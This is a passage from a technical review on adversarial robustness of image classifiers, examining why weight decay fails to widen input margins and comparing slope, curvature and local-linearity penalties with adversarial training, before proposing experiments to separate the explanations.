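A single perturbation z, a positive multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, can then flip the classification of every training example. Subtracting z from any positive example lowers its score to −1 or less, and adding z to any negative example raises its score to 1 or more. The length of z is at most of order √(d/(r²m)).

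The orthogonal example satisfies the condition, since 3,000 is below 10,001/3. With the step sizes from the proof, z is about 8.9 long, so every KKT point is far less robust than the network with one unit per example. The solution with the smallest weights is a KKT point, so the theorem also covers the limit of very weak weight decay.

The proof uses the form of the weights at a KKT point, where each hidden unit's input weights are a weighted sum of training examples and its bias is the sum of the same coefficients. If a unit used a single example with coefficient a, its weights would contribute a·d to its input at that example, but its bias would be only a. A KKT point can't have the large negative biases that the robust network needs to keep its units off.

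For a positive example, moving along −z can't raise the value of any unit that adds to the score. The first part of the move brings every unit that subtracts from the score up to its threshold. The rest increases the total they subtract by at least 2, enough to take the score from 1 to −1. Because z depends only on the training data, the same z works for every example and every network of this kind. Vardi and colleagues connect this with the observations that one perturbation can often fool a real network on many images and that adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

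The theorem tightly limits m, the number of training examples. It would allow at most 1,024 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, even if they were all orthogonal. If the points lie in random directions, the limit is only about √d/log d. Vardi and colleagues can drop the limit on the size of the whole training set if the examples with a score of exactly 1 satisfy the conditions, but it is hard to know in advance when they will.

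The effect also appeared in experiments on cases the theorem doesn't cover. These experiments trained two-layer networks on random points in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples (about 32,000 at the largest size), until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the lowest one. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predictions for all of these examples. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the networks had no pattern to learn, and the experiments measured robustness only on training points.

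### Clustered data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to test data and larger training sets. The data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Points in each cluster vary around its centre with a standard deviation of σ ≤ 1 in every direction. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster.

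With high probability, every KKT point then classifies new examples correctly, so small weights help ordinary generalisation. But if both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of order √(d/k), applied to every example, changes the predictions for nearly all new examples. A network with one unit per cluster also classifies new examples correctly, and it withstands perturbations of up to √d/8. If the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example also classifies new examples correctly and withstands perturbations of up to order √d.

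The formula now contains the number of clusters instead of the number of examples, so collecting more examples from the same clusters doesn't remove the vulnerability. Frei and colleagues explain this vulnerability by comparing the network with a linear classifier. Near a given example, the robust network responds only to changes in the direction of one cluster, whereas a linear classifier responds to changes in all k cluster directions. They proved that networks at KKT points have the same weakness as the linear classifier, even though these networks are non-linear.

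The assumptions remain demanding. The clusters are far enough apart that a linear classifier can separate the two classes, which isn't true of most image datasets. The theorem also limits k according to σ. At d = 10,000 with exactly perpendicular centres, it allows 26 clusters when σ is 0.01 but none when σ is 1. It can hold with σ = 1 only in much higher dimensions.

These theorems describe the end point of training, which can take a very long time to reach. *Feature Averaging* (2024) follows gradient descent on clusters whose centres are perpendicular and of equal length, and finds that the problem appears soon after training starts. As in the network with two shared units, the hidden units learn averages of several cluster centres instead of learning each cluster separately.

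### A different activation function

Small weights favour averaging partly because of how ReLU works. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced ReLU with a polynomial version. If the input weights of a hidden unit are w and its output weight is v, the unit contributes

v · max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

At p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU unit. A larger p reduces the output when x and w point in different directions.

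Two classifiers can separate K perpendicular clusters with centres of length 1. One uses ReLU units that point along the average of each class, and the other uses a polynomial unit for each cluster, with p of at least 2. When the clusters are tight, the first fails at a perturbation length of about 1/√K and the second at about √2/2, which is half the distance between two centres. In the units of the 3,000-point example, these distances are 1.83 and 71.

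The polynomial units stop an attacker from gaining by spreading a perturbation over many clusters. A perturbation of length t, spread evenly over n perpendicular directions, moves the input by t/√n in each. The n units there respond with a total of

n · (t/√n)^p = t^p · n^(1 − p/2).

The total grows as √n when p = 1, doesn't depend on n when p = 2, and shrinks as n increases when p = 3.

The exponent p also changes which network has the smallest weights. To give n clusters a score of 1, separate units need a total squared norm of 2n, while a single unit along their average needs 2n^(p/2). For six clusters and p = 1, the single unit has the smaller total, at 4.9 against 12. With p = 3 its total rises to 29.4, so a preference for small weights favours the separate units, which are more robust.

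Min and Vidal give a different but compatible explanation, based on the directions in which the units turn early in training. They conjectured that gradient flow from small initial weights finds the averaged classifier with p = 1 and the separate one with p ≥ 3. In experiments with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, trained networks came close to these predictions. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) later proved that a two-layer network with a polynomial ReLU can learn an optimally robust classifier for such clusters without training on adversarial examples.

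The 2024 paper also tested the idea on real images, using a network with 500 hidden units trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. The network's robust accuracy under L∞ attacks rose with p, and its clean accuracy rose slightly too. The units didn't learn one digit each, so the theory only partly explains this improvement.

### Longer training and slow convergence

A larger parameter-space margin can still accompany better robustness. Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, without weight decay and with a learning rate that rose as the loss fell. Between epoch 38 and the end of training, the parameter-space margin grew about 21-fold. Over the same period, robust accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack improved on both training and test images, except at the smallest test budgets. After epoch 935, however, robustness improved only slightly,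 or not at all at some budgets, although the margin grew 2.6-fold.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare the end of training with the most robust network available, not with an earlier stage of training. A network can become more robust as its parameter-space margin grows and still end up far from the best input margin. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that longer training doesn't always improve robustness.

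The theorems also don't explain why weight decay would stop helping as networks get deeper. The mismatch between small weights and wide input margins appears with the first non-linear layer, and Vardi and colleagues leave the question of deeper networks open. LeNet has several non-linear layers, yet strong weight decay seemed to make it more robust. If the mismatch matters in practice, its effect probably depends on the data and the activation function as well as depth.

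Even when the smallest weights do give the widest input margin, training may approach it very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU units and one input,

s(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

One example has two training points, x = −1 with a negative label and x = 1 with a positive one. The best boundary is at zero, with an input margin of 1. Gradient descent converges to this boundary, but for almost every starting point with a low enough loss, the remaining gap after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

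Late in training, the boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows only as ln t. Suppose w₁ starts at 2.5, w₂ at −0.5 and both biases at zero, with a learning rate of 0.05. The boundary starts in the best position, but training moves it about 0.17 away within 500 steps. After a million steps it is still 0.08 away, and getting within 0.01 would take about 10⁴⁴ steps.

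Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, and it is for the last few per cent of the margin. But in this example the network already has 92% of the best margin after a million steps, so the slow rate alone can't explain input margins that are many times too narrow.

The analysis doesn't include weight decay, which would remove the delay in this example. Once each unit responds to only one of the two points, the gradient no longer changes w₁ − b₁ or w₂ + b₂, so without weight decay the initial imbalance never disappears. Weight decay multiplies both by 1 − ηλ at every step. With λ = 0.001 and the same learning rate, the boundary would be within 0.01 of its best position after about 60,000 steps. Weight decay moves the boundary in the right direction here because each class has only one example, so small weights can't lead the network to average several.

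## Why controlling the slope is not enough in a highly non-linear network

Tanay and Griffin's second conjecture is that non-linearity may also limit weight decay because weight decay acts on the slope of the score at the training images. In a highly non-linear network, that slope may be a poor guide to the score in the region around each image.

### The estimated distance to the boundary

In a two-layer ReLU network, the score near an image x is a linear function with gradient W₂W₁ˣ. Moving a distance t directly against this gradient changes a positive score to

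s(x) − t · ‖W₂W₁ˣ‖,

which reaches zero at t = s(x)/‖W₂W₁ˣ‖. Calling this distance d(x) gives

s(x) = ‖∇ₓs(x)‖ · d(x).

Tanay and Griffin extend this equation to more layers and other activation functions. If weight decay keeps the slopes small, training pushes towards a larger d(x) even for correctly classified images, as it does with a linear classifier.

For a network, however, d(x) is the distance to the boundary of a linear classifier that matches the network near x. It equals the true distance if the slope stays constant up to the boundary and no other part of the boundary is closer. Otherwise, training can increase d(x) by flattening the score near x, without moving the boundary.

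Suppose the score at x is 1, the slope is 0.1 and the slope grows by 10 per unit of distance. After a distance t the score is

1 − 0.1t − 5t².

The slope at x gives an estimated distance of 10, but the score reaches zero at 0.44. Reducing the slope at x hardly helps, whereas reducing the curvature does:

| Slope at x | Curvature | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.44 |
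| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 3.58 |

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, extended this calculation to many dimensions. Let c be the rise in loss that would make the network misclassify x, g the norm of the loss's gradient at x, and ν its largest curvature in any direction. If the loss is quadratic near x, a successful perturbation must have an L2 length of at least

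(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With c = 1, g = 0.1 and ν = 10, this again gives 0.44. The minimum is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine of the angle between these two directions was 0.43 before adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore moves partly in the direction of greatest curvature.

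### Kinks instead of curves

In a ReLU network the slope changes only in jumps, at the borders between linear regions. Consider a network whose score at a distance t from x is

1 − 0.1t − max(0, t − 0.1) − max(0, t − 0.2) − max(0, t − 0.3) − max(0, t − 0.4).

The score reaches zero at a distance of 0.49, because each ReLU unit adds 1 to the slope once t passes its threshold. Even the quadratic formula gives a distance of 10, because at x the slope is 0.1 and the second derivative is zero.

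To include such jumps, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature over a finite step, by comparing the gradient at x with the gradient a short distance away. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, used a measure that doesn't need second derivatives. Their ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear estimate within a distance ε of an image. No perturbation shorter than ε can succeed if

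c − ω(ε) ≥ ε · ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖,

where ℓ is the loss. In the example, taking the loss to be minus the score, ω(0.4) is 0.6. The left side is then 0.4 and the right side 0.04, so x is safe up to at least 0.4. A small slope makes the right side small, but this is no use if ω(ε) has already used up c.

### A steep slope at the data, or a bend nearby

Weight decay could fail because it doesn't lower the slope at the data, or because it does but the slope rises again within the perturbation budget. Only the second explanation fits Tanay and Griffin's conjecture. Ordinary networks show signs of both problems.

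At its usual strength, weight decay leaves the loss many times steeper at the data than adversarial training does. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the L1 norm of the loss's input gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images. It averaged 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For a base-size Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, the averages were 3,892 and 37. Standard training recipes for both designs include weight decay.

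*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes a small experiment consistent with this. A fully connected network was trained on 1,000 MNIST digits with PGD examples, weight decay and a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input. When the penalty was weak, the Jacobian norms grew during training despite the weight decay.

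Comparing one-step FGSM with PGD shows how non-linear an ordinarily trained network is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained this way had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. For more than a third of the images, an adversarial example existed but one step along the gradient didn't reach it. After some further training on adversarial examples, accuracy rose to 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so the network was more robust and the one-step attack worked nearly as well as the longer one.

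A small loss gradient at an image also gave no protection in the standard ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured. A 10-step PGD attack failed on about 25 of the 10,000 images, whose average gradient norm was only 0.03, but AutoAttack succeeded on all of them. Saturated softmax probabilities could explain this as well as a bend in the loss surface could.

### Penalising the input gradient

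An input-gradient penalty acts on the slope at the data directly, so it can help to tell the two problems apart. If the penalty lowers the slope and the network is still easy to fool, the bends must be responsible. A common form minimises

ℓ(x) + (μ/2) · ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖²

over the training images, where μ sets the strength of the penalty.

Finlay and Oberman derived this penalty from adversarial training with an unusual attacker, who may move an image any distance t but pays t²/(2δ) for it. Let C be the largest curvature of the loss. Moving a distance t raises the loss by at most gt + Ct²/2, and subtracting the cost and maximising over t gives

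½ · δ/(1 − δC) · g².

A gradient penalty with μ = δ/(1 − δC) therefore limits the damage from this attacker, but only if δ is below 1/C. With C = 10, the required μ is 0.1 at δ = 0.05 and 0.9 at δ = 0.09. At δ = 0.1 and above, curvature can cancel the attacker's whole penalty for perturbing the input, so the argument no longer gives a large enough μ. This is a precise version of the second conjecture: a first-order penalty can replace adversarial training only when the curvature is small compared with 1/δ. The penalty may still work beyond that point, because the formula is an upper bound and training with the penalty may also change C.

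In experiments, the penalty made a 34-layer ReLU network much more robust. Finlay and Oberman trained ResNeXt-34, a residual network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 test images in four ways, including one attack that uses no gradients. They counted an image as robust only if it survived all four. These are their L∞ results, restated as accuracies:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
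|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Gradient penalty, μ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Gradient penalty, μ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

They describe adversarial training as better by about 5 points. When tested at 8/255, the network trained at 2/255 is ahead by about that much, but the one trained at 8/255 is ahead by nearly 13 points. Training took 5.2 hours with the stronger gradient penalty, compared with 12.1 hours for adversarial training at 8/255.

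They also estimated input margins, meaning the length of the smallest successful perturbation. With an L2 version of the penalty at μ = 1, the average margin rose from 0.12 to 0.81, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell to 79.7%. The average slope dropped from 3.05 to 0.35 and ω(0.5) dropped from 1.80 to 0.02, so the penalty removed most of the bending as well. For the loss they used here, c can't exceed 1, so the original network's ω(0.5) of 1.80 ruled out any guarantee at a distance of 0.5.

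Finlay and Oberman attribute part of this to how they computed the penalty. Differentiating a gradient takes a lot of computation, so they estimated the slope by comparing the loss at x with the loss a distance h away in the gradient direction. Any bend in the loss within that distance therefore adds to the penalty. But they set h to 0.01, a small fraction of the distances over which they protected the network. They also didn't report the robustness of a network trained with the exact gradient, so it is unclear how much the finite step contributed.

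### A slope penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on clean images only and computed the gradient exactly. Their penalty was proportional to ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁, the rise in loss that a linear approximation predicts for the worst L∞ perturbation of size ε. They started from a Swin transformer already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

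| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 63% of the computation per batch. Two tests suggest that this result is not due to gradient masking, which is a risk with a method that makes gradients small. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based parts raised its success rate by only 0.02 points, and adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network were less effective against the penalised network than direct attacks.

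The penalty applied only at the images themselves, but it also flattened the loss around them. The average gradient norm fell from 28.7 to 0.31, and the average curvature fell from around a million to 0.79. Part of the drop in curvature is automatic, because one component of the loss's curvature grows with the square of the logits' slope. If the logits' slope also fell by a factor of about 90, this component would shrink by a factor of about 8,000, far less than the roughly million-fold drop in average curvature. These averages are rough because curvature varied enormously between images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the penalty's success partly to a bias towards smoothness in modern network designs.

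The remaining difference from adversarial training seems to come from curvature near the data. The adversarially trained network had the same average gradient norm as the network with the slope penalty (0.31) and almost the same curvature (0.75), but its robust accuracy was 4.5 points higher. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images along the path of a PGD attack, the gradient and curvature rose more in the network with the slope penalty. Two networks can thus have equal slopes at the data but different robustness, as the conjecture requires, though here the difference is a few points of robust accuracy and not the whole benefit of adversarial training.

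The length of the gradient may not be the only property that affects robustness. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues rewarded the network for class gradients that followed the edges in the image, without penalising their length. The network reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. The gradients may still have become shorter as a side effect.

*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the slope of the steepest logit and reports better clean and robust accuracy for a 16-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Estimating the penalty only once every few training steps kept the extra training time negligible.

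### Smooth activation functions

Earlier attempts to penalise input gradients had mixed results, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that ReLU was the reason. They made versions of a trained ResNet-50 with GELU and SiLU, two activation functions that resemble ReLU but curve smoothly where ReLU has a kink. After three epochs of adjustment, they trained every version with the gradient penalty and, separately, with PGD adversarial training. The results below give clean accuracy first, then AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255.

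| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% / 6.8% | 59.5% / 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% / 30.0% | 59.3% / 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% / 30.6% | 60.6% / 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty and by 1 point with adversarial training. With GELU or SiLU, the penalty came within 3 points of adversarial training.

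The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed under the penalty, to 16.9%, which means that it never learned the task properly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, because a ReLU network's gradient is not a differentiable function. The ReLU result therefore doesn't prove that a low slope can't protect a network with kinks.

A single unit shows the problem. The output v · max(0, w·x + b) has a slope of |v|‖w‖ when the unit is on and zero when it is off. A small change in b leaves this slope the same unless the unit happens to be exactly at its threshold. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal that lowering b further would switch the unit off and remove its slope. It can reduce the slope of an active unit only by shrinking v and w, much as weight decay does. In a smooth unit the slope changes gradually with b, so training can also lower it by moving the threshold.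 (A penalty on the loss gradient still responds to b through the softmax probabilities, even with ReLU.)

Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 network used ReLU and became much more robust, so ReLU does not always prevent robustness gains. They had less success on ImageNet. Their stronger penalty reduced a ReLU ResNet-50's top-five error from 90% to 53% for perturbations of size 2/255, but only from 99% to 96% at 8/255. Their penalty, its strength and the training method all differed from those of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who found that even smooth networks failed unless trained with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a small initial learning rate. The choice of activation function may therefore matter most when the penalty is strong enough to make training difficult.

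Smoother is not always better, at least in adversarial training. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, used families of activation functions with an adjustable bend. One of them is

(1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αx)),

whose second derivative peaks at α/4. As α increases, the function approaches ReLU. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, and it declined on both sides. The peak for ordinary SiLU is only 0.5, so by this measure it is too smooth. Yu and colleagues ran each setting once. They explain the decline at high values by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, so their results don't show how the activation function changes curvature with respect to the input.

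### Penalising curvature and non-linearity

The slope penalty reduced bending only indirectly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised it directly with a method called CURE (curvature regularisation), which adds

‖∇ₓℓ(x + hz) − ∇ₓℓ(x)‖²

to the loss. Here z is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction, and h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. Because they compare gradients at two separate points, the penalty also works for the kinks of a ReLU network.

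Twenty epochs of CURE raised a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%, and a 28-layer WideResNet reached 41.4%. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%, respectively. With CURE, clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 81.2% for the ResNet-18 and 83.1% for the WideResNet. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, and an attack without gradients was no stronger. CURE doesn't train on the loss at perturbed images, so these results support the claim that lower curvature is a cause of robustness and not just a by-product of adversarial training.

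Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured non-linearity over the whole perturbation budget instead of along one direction. Their measure is

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ₓℓ(x)|,

the largest error of the linear approximation around x. They first tracked it during adversarial training of a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10. With one or two PGD steps per training image, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy was 0%. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy about 46%. The networks trained on weak attacks had learned to bend the loss so that those attacks failed.

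Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both γ and the change in loss that the slope predicts. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for 28-layer WideResNets at 8/255, under an attack that tries every wrong class as a target.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, published network | 80.8% | 37.6% |
| CURE, retrained | 84.3% | 45.4% |
| Adversarial training, retrained | 85.1% | 48.8% |
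| TRADES, retrained | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 51.1% |

The retrained networks used softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth replacement for ReLU, but Qin and colleagues attribute their improvement over published results mainly to a better learning-rate schedule. In a 40-layer network, replacing ReLU with softplus raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points for adversarial training and lowered it by 0.3 points for TRADES. Again, smooth activations made far less difference to methods that train on perturbed images than to the pure slope penalty.

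On the first 1,000 ImageNet test images, a 152-layer ResNet trained with LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR needed two PGD steps per training image instead of 30, which cut training from 36 hours to 7. At 16/255, both methods reached about 6%.

Removing the slope term and keeping only γ reduced robust accuracy from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. Penalising non-linearity alone thus recovers most of the benefit. This may seem odd, since a linear function can be steep, but a loss can't fall below zero. Moving from x in the direction that lowers the loss, the linear approximation and its error give

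0 ≤ ℓ(x − δ) ≤ ℓ(x) − δ·∇ₓℓ(x) + γ,

so the predicted change δ·∇ₓℓ(x) is at most ℓ(x) + γ. Moving the other way raises the loss to at most 2(ℓ(x) + γ). The network keeps the right label as long as the cross-entropy stays below ln 2, or about 0.69, so no perturbation within the budget can succeed if ℓ(x) + γ is below 0.34. Qin and colleagues prove a related bound from a quadratic approximation of the loss.

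The same argument explains how these methods can succeed by making networks more linear, even though Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on too much linearity. CURE and LLR make the loss linear, not the score. For a linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 10 and an image 0.1 from the boundary, a budget of 1 allows the softplus loss to rise from 0.3 to 9.0, while its slope at the image predicts a rise to only 3.0. The difference, γ, is 6. A linear classifier can therefore have a highly non-linear loss when the image is too close to the boundary.

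The success of curvature penalties supports the second conjecture less strongly than it first appears to. Tanay and Griffin's conjecture concerns the network's non-linearity. Penalising the curvature of the loss makes the network less non-linear, but it also pushes the boundary away from the data, which would help even a linear classifier.

Later work has made local linearity enforceable with less computation. *SORA* (2026) describes a penalty called ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. It picks two random points in the perturbation budget around an image and a third point on the line between them. The penalty is the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value predicted by linear interpolation between the other two. This takes three evaluations of the loss and no input gradients. ELLE is mainly used in fast adversarial training with single-step attacks,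 where a network can suddenly become robust to the single-step attack and lose its robustness to stronger ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw such a collapse, which their slope penalty didn't cause, in a Swin transformer trained with FGSM. At one point, the network had 52% accuracy against FGSM and less than 10% against 100-step PGD.

### First-order regularisation in deep networks

A penalty on the slope at clean images works in a deep network, so non-linearity is not a fundamental obstacle to every first-order method. The closest comparison with weight decay comes from 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255. Liang and Huang's ResNet-18 had practically no robust accuracy at any strength of weight decay. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a slightly different ResNet-18 with a slope penalty, and it reached 39.6% robust accuracy and 77.7% clean accuracy.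 Their adversarially trained version reached 42.1% robust accuracy, although Pang and colleagues got 52% from a larger network with better settings.

Depth alone therefore does not prevent regularisation from improving robustness. The slope penalty works in 18-layer and 34-layer networks, and in a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer with smooth activations. LLR, which also searches for the worst bend around each image, works with 152 layers. Both methods act on the network's response to the input, whereas weight decay acts on the weights and can leave that response steep. The steep slope at the data therefore explains weight decay's failure better than nearby bends do, though the bends still seem to lower the robustness achieved with the slope penalty by a few points.

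Smooth activations and weight decay together are not enough to make a network robust. Swin transformers use smooth activations, and their usual training recipe includes weight decay, yet the ordinarily trained Swin transformer had 0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of just 1/255.

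## Experiments that would separate the explanations

A slope penalty can make a deep network robust where weight decay fails, but the comparisons that show this come from different research groups, which used different networks and training recipes. A study that changed one suspected cause at a time, and swept λ each time, could show which cause matters. This section proposes such a study. Nobody appears to have run all of it, though researchers have varied λ at a single depth, trained networks with and without batch normalisation, swapped activation functions and raised the training temperature. Most of them kept λ fixed or trained on adversarial examples, so little of this work isolates the effect of weight decay.

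Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with several values of λ, and no value made the network robust. They tested only one network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shallower one would have become more robust.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, the "benefit" is the increase in the median input margin when λ goes from zero to its best value. The "estimated distance" is the score gap divided by the norm of its gradient, which equals the input margin if the network is linear.

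| Explanation | Expected result if it is right | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit scale | Fixing the logit scale removes the benefit, and lowering the scale at a fixed λ restores it | λ still changes input margins at a fixed logit scale |
| Batch normalisation | Removing normalisation restores the benefit at every depth | Deep networks without normalisation gain nothing either |
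| Loose layer norms | Weight decay shrinks the layer norms but hardly changes the estimated distance | The estimated distance rises strongly with λ |
| Parameter-space margin | The parameter-space margin grows, but the input margin stays far below that of another network that fits the data | Both margins grow together, up to the widest known input margin |
| Non-linearity near the data | Weight decay raises the estimated distance but not the input margin, and the benefit shrinks as the activation function bends more | The benefit is the same however much the activation function bends |
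| Underfitting | A network without weight decay has the same margins if training stops at the same clean accuracy | Weight decay still changes margins at matched clean accuracy |

### Measurements that rescaling cannot change

Weight decay changes the size of the logits, so the study needs measurements that stay the same when someone multiplies all the logits by a constant. The most direct is the length of the smallest successful perturbation, d(x). The estimated distance also qualifies:

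d̂(x) = min over k ≠ y of (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖.

The norm in the denominator is L2 for L2 perturbations and L1 for L∞ perturbations. The ratio

R(x) = d̂(x) / d(x)

then measures how badly the slope at x predicts the distance to the boundary. It is 1 for a linear network and above 1 if the score falls faster on the way to the boundary than the slope at x suggests.

Suppose a two-class network has a score gap of 2 at an image, the gradient of the gap has norm 4, and the smallest successful perturbation has length d = 0.25. The estimated distance d̂ is 2/4 = 0.5, so R = d̂/d = 2. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the gap to 20 and the gradient norm to 40, so d̂, d and R stay the same. However, the norm of the cross-entropy loss gradient falls from 0.48 to about 0.00000008. Researchers who measured only the loss gradient could therefore mistake a change in confidence for a change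 in robustness.

An attack can only overestimate d(x), so a weak one would make a network look both more robust and more linear than it is. Misclassified images have a margin of zero, so the comparison of R should use only images that all the networks classify correctly.

For L∞ attacks, the shape of the gradient matters as well as its length. Lunk and colleagues used a measure called Hoyer sparsity, which rescaling also leaves unchanged. For a gradient g with d components it is

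(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1),

which is 0 if all components have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. In a two-layer network that told frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, it was about 0.12 with or without weight decay and 0.20 after adversarial training. With 3,072 inputs, that increase lowers ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ from about 49 to 45. If the L2 slope stayed the same, the estimated L∞ distance would grow by only about a tenth, so sparser gradients can explain only a small part of what adversarial training achieves.

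Researchers also need a direct measure of bending. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* estimates the density of kinks near the data by adding random noise of a fixed size σ to each unit's bias. This estimate depends on the size of the weights. For a unit with one input and weight w, the estimated density at the kink is |w|/(σ√(2π)), so halving the weight and bias halves the density even though the kink stays in the same place. This may partly explain why the paper found lower density with stronger weight decay. A safer measure is the share of ReLU units that switch on or off between an image and its nearest adversarial example, because multiplying a unit's weights and bias by a positive constant doesn't change which inputs activate it.

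### Varying depth

Studies of depth give mixed results, and most concern adversarial training. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared 343 depth settings and 512 width settings on CIFAR-10. It found that neither depth nor width correlated substantially with robustness, but robustness varied a lot among networks that needed the same amount of computation. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared a 46-layer WideResNet with a wider 28-layer one that took about as long to train. The deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher without extra training data and 0.66 points higher with it.

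The position of the layers also matters. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) narrowed the three stages of a 34-layer WideResNet one at a time. Narrowing either of the first two stages reduced robustness, while narrowing the last stage could improve it. Removing layers had a similar effect. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about depth if one adds layers at the start of a network and the other adds them at the end. The proposed study would add the same number of layers to every stage. It would run the comparison twice, once with the width fixed and once with the number of parameters fixed, since no single comparison can fix both.

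Another difficulty is that deeper networks may fit the training data at a different speed. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared networks of the same depth, width and number of parameters, with and without shortcuts. Shortcuts usually made a network more robust, but at two depths the networks with shortcuts were less robust. They had reached zero training loss so quickly that their weights stopped changing before the stage of training in which robustness usually rose most. The proposed study should therefore record each network's training loss alongside its robustness, and compare networks at several points in training.

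The networks should also have the same type of architecture. Saether and colleagues found that weight decay affects training differently in convolutional and fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, it damps the oscillations that occur when the sharpness of the loss reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, the limit for stable training. In fully connected networks, strong enough weight decay keeps the sharpness well below that limit. Comparing a shallow fully connected network with a deep convolutional one would not separate this difference from the effect of depth.

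### Attacks, λ and repeated runs

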